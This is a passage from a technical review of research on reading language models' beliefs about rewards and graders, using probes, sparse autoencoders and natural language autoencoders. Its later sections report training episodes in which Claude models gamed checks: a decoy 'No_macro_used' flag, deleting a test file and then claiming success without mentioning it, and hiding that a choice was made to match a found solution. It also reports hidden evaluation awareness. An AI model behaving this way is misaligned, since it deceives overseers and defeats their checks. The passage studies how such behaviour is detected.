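$$1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{edited}}\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{unedited}}\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})}.$$

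An edit with no effect scores 0%, a perfect edit scores 100%, and an edit that moves the prediction away from the target scores below zero. The researchers left out cases where the old and new beliefs imply nearly the same prediction, leaving about 70% to 78% of the batch. In the main experiment, the edits closed about 98% of the gap to the target. Since the target includes the unchanged belief about the other machine, an edit that greatly disturbed that belief would have scored lower.

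The percentage is slightly higher than it would be if measured by the difference in probability, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the error when the error is small. Suppose a prediction has two outcomes, and the unedited transformer gives the first a probability of 0.80, the target is 0.30 and the edited transformer gives 0.37. The edit has closed 98% of the gap in Kullback–Leibler divergence but only 86% of the difference in probability.

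When Ehrlich and colleagues moved a belief only part of the way towards its replacement, the prediction moved by 81% to 99% of the amount that Bayes' rule requires at every step. The lever example shows why this kind of graded test is needed.

However, the edits came after the last layer, when only a normalisation step and the output step remained. The experiment therefore shows that the output step uses the belief to predict the next token. It does not test whether the transformer uses that belief to form its later beliefs, and an agent's reward belief would have to influence many later steps to affect its plans.

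### Reading and writing in different directions

Ehrlich and colleagues could not get good results by inverting their probes and had to fit the map from beliefs to activations instead. This matters for monitoring because a probe can use any direction that cleanly encodes the belief, including one along which the activations hardly vary and which has little effect on the output. The directions used by the probes were nearly at right angles to those used in the successful edits, with a mean overlap of 0.05.

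If steering along a probe's weights has no effect, the network may still depend on the belief, because the experimenter may have steered in the wrong direction. Further training could also change the directions a probe reads from without changing what the network does.

The subspaces that encoded beliefs about different machines also overlapped more than the term "separate subspaces" suggests. Depending on the experiment, 13% to 58% of the directions that encoded one belief lay within those that encoded the others. Removing the shared part from the edits usually changed the results by only a few percentage points.

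### Processes that resisted steering

Patching failed when one of the machines was a simple nonunifilar source (SNS), a two-state process in which one symbol appears only when the machine resets. The transformers trained on these loops also predicted almost optimally.

| Machines in the loop | Belief edited | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 first, then fractal2 | either | about 98% |
| Mess3 first, then SNS | Mess3 | 74% |
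| Mess3 first, then SNS | SNS | 90% |
| SNS first, then Mess3 | SNS | 69% |
| SNS first, then Mess3 | Mess3 | −41% |

In the last row, the edit left the prediction further from the target than no edit would have. Removing the edit's overlap with the SNS belief raised the score to 14%, so the original edit had been damaging that belief, which it was meant to leave alone. Overlap does not explain the failures in general, because edits worked well on other loops with similar overlap. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know what caused the failures.

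Hiding part of the sequence, which the researchers call coarse-graining, makes beliefs about the two machines correlated, so a separate list for each machine no longer suffices. An observer who cannot see a machine's output has to consider every symbol it might have sent, and each possibility implies something different about both machines. In tests on pairs of machines with five hidden states and three symbols each, the correct beliefs varied in about 8 dimensions when both streams were visible and about 22 when one was hidden, even though the observer received less information.

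The trained transformers followed the same pattern less neatly. Across five random versions of the machines, they needed 16 components on average with both streams visible, and 28 or 27 with one hidden, depending on which. The number rose in all ten comparisons, once by only two components. At a threshold of 80% of the variation, there was no consistent difference.

A language model normally doesn't see its grader's output either. If its clues about the grader are also evidence about other things it is trying to infer, its correct reward belief will be tied to its beliefs about those things. A reward belief is therefore less likely than most to have a separate subspace.

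### Demands on a reward-belief probe

Neither study decodes a reward belief, since neither involves rewards. The methods do suggest how to test a probe that claims to read one.

The test inputs would need to vary the evidence about the grader while holding everything else fixed, and then hold that evidence fixed while varying everything else, to rule out a probe that reads a correlate such as problem difficulty. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues could vary one process and hold the other four fixed because they had built all five. They note that the method does not work when the factors depend on each other. In a language model, a sentence that reveals the grader may also change what the model infers about the user.

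A probe for the reward belief alone also needs a second probe for combinations of beliefs, such as "the grader rewards passing tests and nobody will read the code". The probability of a combination is not a linear function of the two separate probabilities, even when the beliefs are independent. If a linear probe recovers it more accurately than a linear function of the separate probabilities could, the network encodes more than the two separate beliefs.

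The results suggest that interventions should be based on an estimate of how the activations change with the belief, rather than on the probe's weights. Researchers should also check that the intervention leaves unchanged the beliefs that should stay the same. Otherwise, someone who steers a model to reduce its awareness of a grader could also change its view of the task and mistake the result for an effect of the reward belief. But estimating how activations change with beliefs requires the correct belief for many inputs, which researchers don't have for a language model.

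Both groups also knew the parts in advance. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any pair of symbol streams can be described as two machines in a feedback loop, so the existence of such a description is not evidence that a network uses it. They also leave open which description a transformer would use when the same data allow several. A large model might have no single part that corresponds to "what the grader rewards". Ehrlich and colleagues say the pivotal next step is to find beliefs without a known answer to fit them to, and suggest trying sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

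## Searching for beliefs in pretrained language models

Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for ordinary text, or even list the hidden variables that a language model tracks in it. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) therefore searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for beliefs by their geometric shape alone. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose a task simple enough that they always knew the true state of the world, and trained probes to read that state from a model's activations.

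### A search by shape

If a model tracks a variable with three possible values, its beliefs should fill a triangle, as they did for Mess3. More values call for a simplex, the equivalent shape in more dimensions. Levinson's search has four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of learned features, breaks the residual stream at layer 20 into 16,384 features. Each feature adds its own direction to the stream.
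2. A clustering algorithm groups features whose directions lie near the same low-dimensional subspace. Levinson ran it once with 512 groups and once with 768.
3. A second autoencoder takes the part of the activations that a group accounts for and describes it as a mixture of a few extreme points, the corners of a simplex. The weights in the mixture add up to 1, as probabilities do. Levinson looked for the number of corners beyond which adding more barely improved the fit, and kept groups with at least three, since two corners only make a line.
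4. The surviving groups go through tests of whether the mixture weights matter to the model.

To validate the method, Levinson trained a small transformer on data much like that of Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, in which three Mess3 machines and two Bloch Walks together generate each token. The search produced six groups of features without using the correct beliefs. Five of the groups each matched a different process, and the sixth was noise. The $R^2$ between a group and the correct beliefs about its process ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.61. But these figures come from the best of many settings, and Levinson could judge the settings against the correct beliefs, which are not available for Gemma.

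In Gemma, the search yielded 13 candidates with 4 to 26 features each. Eleven were triangles and two had four corners.

### A belief or a cluster of features

The fitting step returns mixture weights for almost any group of features, so the weights alone prove little. Levinson's main worry is tiling, in which a sparse autoencoder covers a continuous shape with features that each respond to one region of it. Tiling is common, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports it for years and days of the week. Features like these could outline a triangle even if the model doesn't use the positions inside it.

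Levinson reasons that in a real mixture, the full set of weights should predict Gemma's next token better than any single feature does. For each candidate, the test takes the 50 tokens whose probabilities vary most and predicts their log-probabilities twice, from the mixture weights and from the best single feature. It does this separately for text near the corners of the simplex and text in its interior. Five of the 13 candidates passed in at least one region, and two of them in both:

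| Group | Features | What the corners seem to distinguish | Weights win near corners | Weights win in interior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Content words, function words, specialised terms | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | Simple, formal and complex syntax | 100% | 58% |
| 512_471 | 10 | Grammatical person or complexity | 0% | 84% |
| 512_504 | 22 | Function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% |
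| 768_596 | 6 | Third, first and second person | 98% | 16% |

Levinson concludes that the test rules out tiling for these five, but the test is easy to pass. Suppose a group of features only marks which of three equally common kinds of text the model is reading, and some token has a log-probability of −1, −2 or −3 depending on the kind. The mixture weights identify the kind, so they explain all the variation in log-probability. The best single feature can only separate one kind from the other two, so it explains 75%. The weights therefore do better than any single feature even though the model has no graded belief. Pure categories would leave the interior of the triangle empty, so it is harder to explain success there this way, but overlapping features could still produce it. A stronger test would compare the weights with several features used together.

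The comparison with random groups is also weaker than it looks. Levinson sorted the features into random groups and put the three that passed the geometric screening through the same test, and all three failed. (A caption in the paper lists one of them as passing in the interior, but the results show none.) If random groups were just as likely to pass as real ones, all three would still fail about 29% of the time.

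Levinson also steered Gemma towards each corner and had another language model judge whether the text it produced matched the corner's description. This test requires descriptions that the judge can recognise in ordinary text, and four of the five groups in the table didn't have them. The remaining group, 768_596, had the highest score, 0.419. The random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, about the same as most of the real ones.

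Group 768_596 is therefore the only candidate supported by both prediction and steering, and that support covers only part of the triangle. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner, although most of the examples near a corner were near that one. In the interior, where a belief divided among three possibilities would appear, the mixture weights predicted nothing. The evidence fits a contrast between first-person and third-person text at least as well as it fits a belief over three states. Levinson calls the results preliminary.

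### Supplying the missing answer

Levinson uses Gemma's own next-token prediction as a stand-in for the correct belief. Even complete success on that measure would show only that the mixture weights carry information about what Gemma predicts, not that they are probabilities or that they are correct. Levinson argues that confirming a belief would require datasets with reliable labels for the hidden variable, and that these do not yet exist for features of discourse such as grammatical person.

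Two later studies use artificial data, for which the correct beliefs can be computed. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models 20,000-letter prompts, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not trained on these sources and had to work out the rules from the prompt. Their predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the activations at the last 5,000 positions recovered the correct beliefs with a peak $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the source.

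To check how much of that fit might be due to the probe itself, Balcells and colleagues also prompted the models with letters drawn independently, which leaves no hidden state to track. They then calculated the beliefs of a reader who wrongly assumed that a hidden Markov model had produced the last few letters. Probes also recovered these beliefs surprisingly well in three of the four families of sources, probably by computing them from the model's record of recent letters. Sequences from the real sources gave a better fit in most cases, and only that difference suggests that the model tracks the hidden state.

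When Balcells and colleagues replaced the decoded belief at the last ten positions, in roughly the final third of the layers, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. But the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the edit may have worked only through them. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

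*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought the test closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it at every token along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea knew the rules for switching and how each direction changed the probability of every token, which made it possible to calculate the correct belief about the active direction throughout the text. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents.

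A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs from this transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's most probable direction was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. However, a control transformer trained on text where the direction jumped at random, instead of moving around the ring, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and only about 0.08 comes from learning how they follow one another. Jerpelea did not test whether the decoded belief affects the transformer's output.

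In both studies, the correct belief is known because the experimenters chose the hidden variable. The studies show that models can track such a variable, but not which variables a language model tracks in text that people wrote. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) maps a language model's beliefs about streams of numbers. It leaves natural language open because the quantities to measure are harder to identify there.

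### A key, a door and a visible grid

Okcu and colleagues avoided the problem by studying a task whose state they could look up. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a nine-by-nine grid, pick up a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At every step the prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent had the key. The model then reasoned in text and chose one of four moves. The researchers analysed 3,194 such decisions.

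They trained three probes on the activations, one for the agent's position, one for whether it had the key and one for whether the door was open. The key and door probes were linear, while the position probe was a small neural network. Multiplying the three outputs gives a single distribution over complete states,

$$\hat q(s)\;\propto\; q_{\text{pos}}(x,y)\;q_{\text{key}}(h)\;q_{\text{door}}(d),$$

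rescaled over the 142 states that can occur. Here $x$ and $y$ are the position, and $h$ and $d$ record the key and the door. The product omits any link between the three beliefs, apart from ruling out impossible combinations.

The researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning, just before the move. On states that the probes had not trained on, accuracy fell between the two points:

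| Probe | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Guessing among the 39 open cells would give the exact position 2.6% of the time.

### The gap between belief and action

To compare a belief with an action, Okcu and colleagues also needed to know what the agent prefers. They estimated this from its behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would make the observed choices sensible. Let $g(s)$ be the estimated value of a state and $T(s,a)$ the state that follows from action $a$. The belief–action gap for the chosen action $a$ is

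$$R=\max_{a'}\,\mathbf{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbf{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

The gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best single action under the decoded belief. In an example constructed for the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, while moving up has 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. An agent that knew its exact state before choosing could expect 5.34, which is 1.39 more than moving up. That 1.39 is the value of knowing the state, and adding it to the gap gives an expected regret of 2.87.

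| Average per decision | All decisions, before → after reasoning | States new to the probes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.316 → 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 → 0.314 | 0.384 → 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.700 → 0.670 |
| Entropy (spread) of the decoded belief | 1.494 → 2.085 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings the agent's actions closer to its beliefs even though the decoded beliefs become less precise. But a less precise probe can shrink the gap by itself. For example, an agent might go down in a cell where going up is worth 2 and going down is worth 0. If the decoded belief puts all its probability on that cell, the gap is 2. If the belief is split evenly between that cell and one where the values are reversed, both moves have an expected value of 1, so the gap is zero and the value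 of knowing the state rises from 0 to 1, although the agent's action is the same. The averages in the table changed in the same directions, with the gap falling and the value of knowing the state rising.

The estimated values are another weak point. The agent had four options for each move, and the values predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Since the method fits the values to the agent's own moves, a better fit after reasoning would also tend to reduce the gap. The main figures therefore don't establish that the agent came to act more on its beliefs.

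Interventions could have helped to settle this, but the paper's targeted the choice of action. Adding a direction associated with a move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random direction did. The paper did not test whether the agent would move accordingly if the decoded position, key or door were changed.

### Asking the model

The researchers also questioned the model directly. In a separate run they showed it the same grid and asked, for example, whether the cell to its left was a wall. On 15 decisions they compared its answers with what they could decode from the activations behind the original move:

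| Correct out of 15: is the next cell blocked? | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Probe before reasoning | 11 | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| Probe after reasoning | 11 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The answers were more accurate, but they are not necessarily better evidence of the belief behind the move. When questioned, the model inspects the grid again and may notice a wall that played no part in its decision. In three cases the agent walked into a wall although it correctly answered that the way was blocked. It may have known about the wall and ignored it, or it may have considered the wall only when asked. We cannot tell which from the answers.

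For 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues repeated the questions at many points during the reasoning. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of these did any of its six answers about the current state switch between right and wrong at the same moment. Adding the answers to a forecast of whether a good choice was about to turn bad still raised the forecast's average precision from 0.273 to 0.334.

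In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a simulated household that kept searching for objects they had already seen. The researchers added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history and compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no". The agents often expected the wrong result from an action and still believed it after seeing the real one, which the paper calls belief inertia. Some researchers also call this kind of questioning "probing", but it reads the model's output, so it measures what the model would answer if asked. It can still reveal a false belief, which is difficult for a probe that has learned to output the truth.

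### What a probe trained on the truth measures

Okcu and colleagues trained their probes on the real position, key and door, because they had no record of what the model believed about them. Ortega and colleagues' argument about predictors also applies to such a probe. The best possible output of a probe trained with the usual log loss is $P(s\mid u)$, the probability of the true state $s$ given the activations $u$. This is what an ideal reader of the activations should believe, which may differ from what the network believes.

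Suppose the model misreads the grid and plans its route from the wrong cell. Its activations may contain both the mistaken position and an accurate trace of the prompt. Training rewards the probe for using the accurate trace, so the probe outputs the correct cell while the model acts on the wrong one. Okcu and colleagues' results show that activations can contain much that the agent does not act on. In a separate experiment with a four-room grid, a value model fitted to the activations matched the agent's own moves 45.4% of the time, but when fitted to optimal moves instead, it matched those 96.0% of the time. The activations evidently held enough information to work out the best move, but the agent had not necessarily done so.

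A probe can also make the model look less certain than it is. The prompt shows the true state, so the correct belief puts all its probability on that state. Any spread in the decoded belief comes from an error by the model or the probe. The loss of accuracy after reasoning may only mean that the activations at the last few tokens no longer encode the position, which the model can still look up in the prompt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) found in a similar grid task that reasoning shifts the activations away from the layout and towards the next move.

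Okcu and colleagues took their setup from that study, which made the whole grid visible partly so that the agent would not need beliefs about hidden states. This keeps the task simple but removes the situations in which a belief would differ from the truth. A better test would give the agent misleading evidence, such as a false statement that it has the key, and check whether the probe's output matches the statement or the facts. Okcu and colleagues say that their probes establish what is decodable but do not give direct access to the model's beliefs.

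Neither Okcu and colleagues nor Levinson looked for a reward belief. Levinson's candidates concern grammar and style, and the grid agent already knows it has to reach the goal. The values Okcu and colleagues estimated describe which moves the agent tends to choose, not what it believes will earn a reward. A probe for reward beliefs would face the same problem if researchers trained it to predict which grader was actually in use. It could succeed by finding clues to the grader in the activations, even if the model had drawn no conclusion from them.

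## Beliefs about graders in Claude's training

Nobody has the labelled examples needed to train a probe for a language model's beliefs about its grader, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need labels. One model describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used NLAs to look for grader awareness, a model's representation that something will grade its output. This is probably the closest anyone has come to reading a reward belief in a frontier model.

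### How an NLA learns to describe activations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy becomes the verbaliser. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder, whose embedding the researchers replace with the activation. The verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs. The other copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and outputs a vector.

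If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error, and the researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbf{E}\,\|h-AR(z)\|^2,\qquad \text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbf{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}.$$

The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 if it is always exactly right.

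A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbaliser to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the lists, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main stage of training doesn't use the lists. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded more for closer reconstructions, while the reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The NLAs in the paper reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

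The main stage doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The opening stage is a less obvious source of error. It teaches the verbaliser to write as if it were reporting a model's thoughts, using lists of guesses that another model made from the text alone. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

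An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Mikulik and colleagues' overwriting test suggested that a small share of the variance can strongly affect a network's output, so a belief could influence behaviour and still be missing from the description.

NLAs take a lot of compute to run because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to apply one to every token of a production training run. They instead sample a few dozen tokens from each transcript, which affects all the rates that follow.

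### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description said that the text referred to a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which it never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the texts from many descriptions and check them against the texts. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training.

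The descriptions are more reliable about a text's theme than about names or quotations, and even their false claims usually relate to the topic. A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

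These errors were measurable only because anyone can check what a text contains. A description that mentions a grader is a claim about what the model represents, which no one can check by reading the text. The error patterns may or may not be the same for such claims.

The verbaliser may also draw a conclusion that the model has not drawn. This was already a worry with Mikulik and colleagues' small decoder, and a verbaliser is a complete language model, which can infer more. If an activation records only that Claude is repairing an unfamiliar program that comes with tests, the verbaliser might add that someone is probably grading the repair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser can make few such inferences because it sees a single activation and cannot combine clues from the whole transcript, but they accept that the problem remains possible in principle.

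### Tests with an expected answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a reward belief directly in a toy problem from Nitishinskaya and Schoen. A line of code in the system prompt gives a reward of 0.2 for an even number, and the user then asks for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number, without mentioning the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. The NLA descriptions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and some suggested that the model suspected an alignment test.

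The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the token at the end of the reward line. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations at that one token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. Claude still answered with a number every time, so the edit had not simply confused it. The edit added no mention of odd numbers, so it probably did not work by promoting a particular word.

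The result fits a change in the reward belief, but a push towards "penalty" might instead make the model more obedient in general, and here obedience means giving an odd number. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by letting the user ask for any number. A model that had come to expect a penalty for even numbers should still switch to odd ones, while a model that was only more obedient would have no reason to. The behaviour also depends on the size of the reward and on sampling details, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

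Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the model that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the model's behavior without searching the training data, whereas SAEs did not reliably help. But the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the biases, and part of what it wrote may have come from that knowledge.

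The choice of layer also mattered in that test. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced text about reward-model biases. One trained on a layer two thirds of the way through produced text about individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not about the reason for them. A model may therefore have a reward belief even if an NLA's output at one layer doesn't mention it.

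### Evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that someone is testing it. This differs from grader awareness because a model can suspect a safety test without any idea of how someone will score it. The measurement works the same way. They took 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation.

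Anthropic reports a rate of 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and under 1% for ordinary use. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

Since nobody knows how strongly Claude suspected a test, the researchers changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. In all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they steered Claude towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one. The rewriting test is more informative, because in the steering test the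 verbaliser may only be reporting a concept that the experimenters added to the activations.

These tests show that the measured rate moves in the right direction, but a rate of 26% does not mean that Claude assigns a 26% probability to being tested. The rate also depends heavily on the number of tokens. If each token had an independent 0.6% chance of being flagged, 26% of 50-token transcripts would contain at least one flag, compared with 84% of 300-token transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, it detected less awareness than Claude expressed openly, because the open remarks were only a small part of a long reply and even the descriptions of the tokens next to them did not mention a test.

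### Two episodes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview

A system card is a developer's report on the abilities and risks of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes two training episodes in which NLA descriptions mentioned a grader but the model's own text did not.

In one episode, the instructions ruled out macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable named No_macro_used to True and never used it again. The NLA described these tokens as a "compliance marker" for possible checkers and a trick to get past checks on the code. Someone who read only the script might well reach the same conclusion from the variable's name. Other descriptions also mentioned file restrictions that the grader would probably check, but nothing in the output confirms these restrictions.

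In the other episode, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted the file containing that test, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success on all five tests without mentioning the deletion. The NLA descriptions at that point included worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

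Anthropic is inclined to trust the reading in this episode because the descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, and repetition is one sign that a claim is true. But the system prompt included a sentence about where most of the model's reward would come from. Traces of that sentence could persist in later activations and produce the same repetition, even if the model wasn't reasoning about it.

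The researchers also searched the activations with SAEs and found a feature for knowingly breaking rules, which was active during the deletion, but none for grader awareness. They did not test whether the awareness affected the model's behavior in either episode, and they describe the phenomenon as rare.

### Nominal and exploitative awareness

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports how common grader awareness was in coding environments used for training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. The measurements come from another version of that model, which differs from the released one in ways that could change the results significantly. The results are also self-reported. The June rates may not hold for newer models, including the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude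 Mythos 5.1.

The researchers sorted the environments by the risk of "grader hacking", meaning that a model exploits a model-based grader to get a higher reward. They based this on the kinds of prompts and the aims of each environment, but the card does not list the exact criteria. They then measured awareness in three steps:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the text that the model wrote in an episode and ran the NLA on their activations.
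2. They judged whether each description showed grader awareness.
3. They gave a Claude model any descriptions that did, along with the nearby text and a summary of the environment and the episode. Claude decided whether the episode showed unverbalised grader awareness and, if so, which kind.

Awareness is nominal if the descriptions only mention that a grader exists, and exploitative if they indicate that the model is considering how the grader will interpret its actions. The second category is broad enough to include behavior that isn't cheating. For example, a student who writes out every step because the examiner wants to see them is also considering how the examiner will interpret the answer.

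In an example from elsewhere in the card that comes closer to cheating, a coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the history of the files it was working on. Nothing forbade it to look. The agent chose a name in its code to match the solution, but in its visible reasoning it presented the choice as ordinary engineering. The NLA described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just an attempt to match the grader. The agent did not mention the solution it had found in its final report to the user.

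Both kinds of awareness were much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. The card gives the rates only in charts. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor that summarised the card on its blog, about 24% of episodes in the high-risk environments showed grader awareness and 6% showed the exploitative kind. The card's text does not confirm either number.

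If flags were independent, flagging about one token in every 180 would be enough to flag 24% of episodes at 50 tokens per episode. A small rate of false alarms could therefore produce many of these episodes, although Claude's second review should remove some of them. But the researchers sampled the same number of tokens in the low-risk environments and found much less awareness there, so a constant rate of false alarms cannot explain the difference. The second review is a more serious concern for the exploitative category, because Claude saw a summary of each environment and may have judged the same description more harshly if the summary suggested that a grader could be exploited. A reviewer who did not know the environment would have given a cleaner comparison.

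The difference between environments is surprising in one respect, because every training episode is scored, so a correct belief that a score is coming would be close to certainty in all of them. The belief may differ because it is more useful in some environments than in others. If automatic tests decide the reward, a working program earns it whatever the model believes about the tests, but if another model judges how the work is presented, it helps to know what that judge scores highly. Duan and colleagues made a similar point about recurrent agents.

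### The rise during training

The researchers repeated the measurement on snapshots from different points in training. In the high-risk environments, nominal and exploitative awareness both increased, though the increase in nominal awareness was clearer.

The theory of meta-learning would predict this. As Claude repeatedly encounters the same kinds of environment, a prompt that resembles them should become better evidence of how the grader will score the work. The researchers likewise conclude that their training encourages grader awareness.

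The NLA might also work better on some snapshots than on others, which could create a false trend. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, but that they did not study this carefully. The researchers also used a monitor that does not depend on the NLA. It checks only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that do not exist in the task. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did, but its rate also rose.

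### Contrastive probes and sparse autoencoders

Because NLAs can invent things, the researchers checked the result with probes that they built from pairs of short prompts. They recorded the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of versions that added some fact about grading. One version added only that this was a training episode. Others added that the Assistant would be graded on correctness or on style, or that it was using a style that exploits an LLM judge. Subtracting the plain version from one of the others gives a direction $v$. For each of the 50 tokens in an episode, the probe's score is

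$$s_t=\frac{(h_t-\bar h)\cdot v}{\|h_t-\bar h\|\;\|v\|},$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at that token and $\bar h$ is the average of all the activations they collected. The score is positive if the activation differs from the average in the direction of $v$.

Scores were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they were also higher in the episodes that the NLA had flagged. The second comparison is better evidence, since environments of different types differ in many ways that could affect a probe, and it suggests that the verbaliser's references to graders are unlikely to be fabrications. The probe and the verbaliser could still both be responding to something that often accompanies grader awareness, such as writing that draws attention to its own quality.

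The card compares only groups of episodes, so it does not show how often the two methods agree on a single one. Anthropic did make that comparison for evaluation awareness, using NLAs, contrastive probes and a follow-up question that asked the model how likely it was that it had been in a test. All three methods could distinguish tests from real coding sessions, but their scores for individual transcripts were only weakly correlated. Anthropic says that the methods may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that some of them may be noisy or flawed. If scores for grader awareness are also weakly correlated, the methods could be good enough to compare environments but too unreliable to judge a single episode.

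Anthropic's researchers again failed to find grader awareness with SAEs. They suggest that their SAEs have no suitable features or that their way of interpreting features is inadequate, perhaps because grader awareness is a complex idea that combines several others. An SAE might have separate features for writing code, receiving a score and being in training, but none for the combination. Ehrlich and colleagues had suggested using this family of methods to look for beliefs, but it has not worked so far for what may be the most relevant belief in a frontier model.

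### Steering against grader awareness

The researchers then tested whether the representation affects behaviour. They subtracted a grader-awareness direction from the activations at every layer while the model worked in a random sample of high-risk environments. They tried three directions, built from prompts about being graded in a training environment, about exploiting an LLM judge, and about using a style that exploits one. As a control, they used the difference between a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They kept the steering weak enough that output quality hardly suffered.

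They counted three habits in the text that the model wrote for users:

- It described minor decisions as judgement calls.
- It drew attention to its own good conduct, which the researchers call "virtue signaling".
- It declared explicitly that it had followed the user's instructions.

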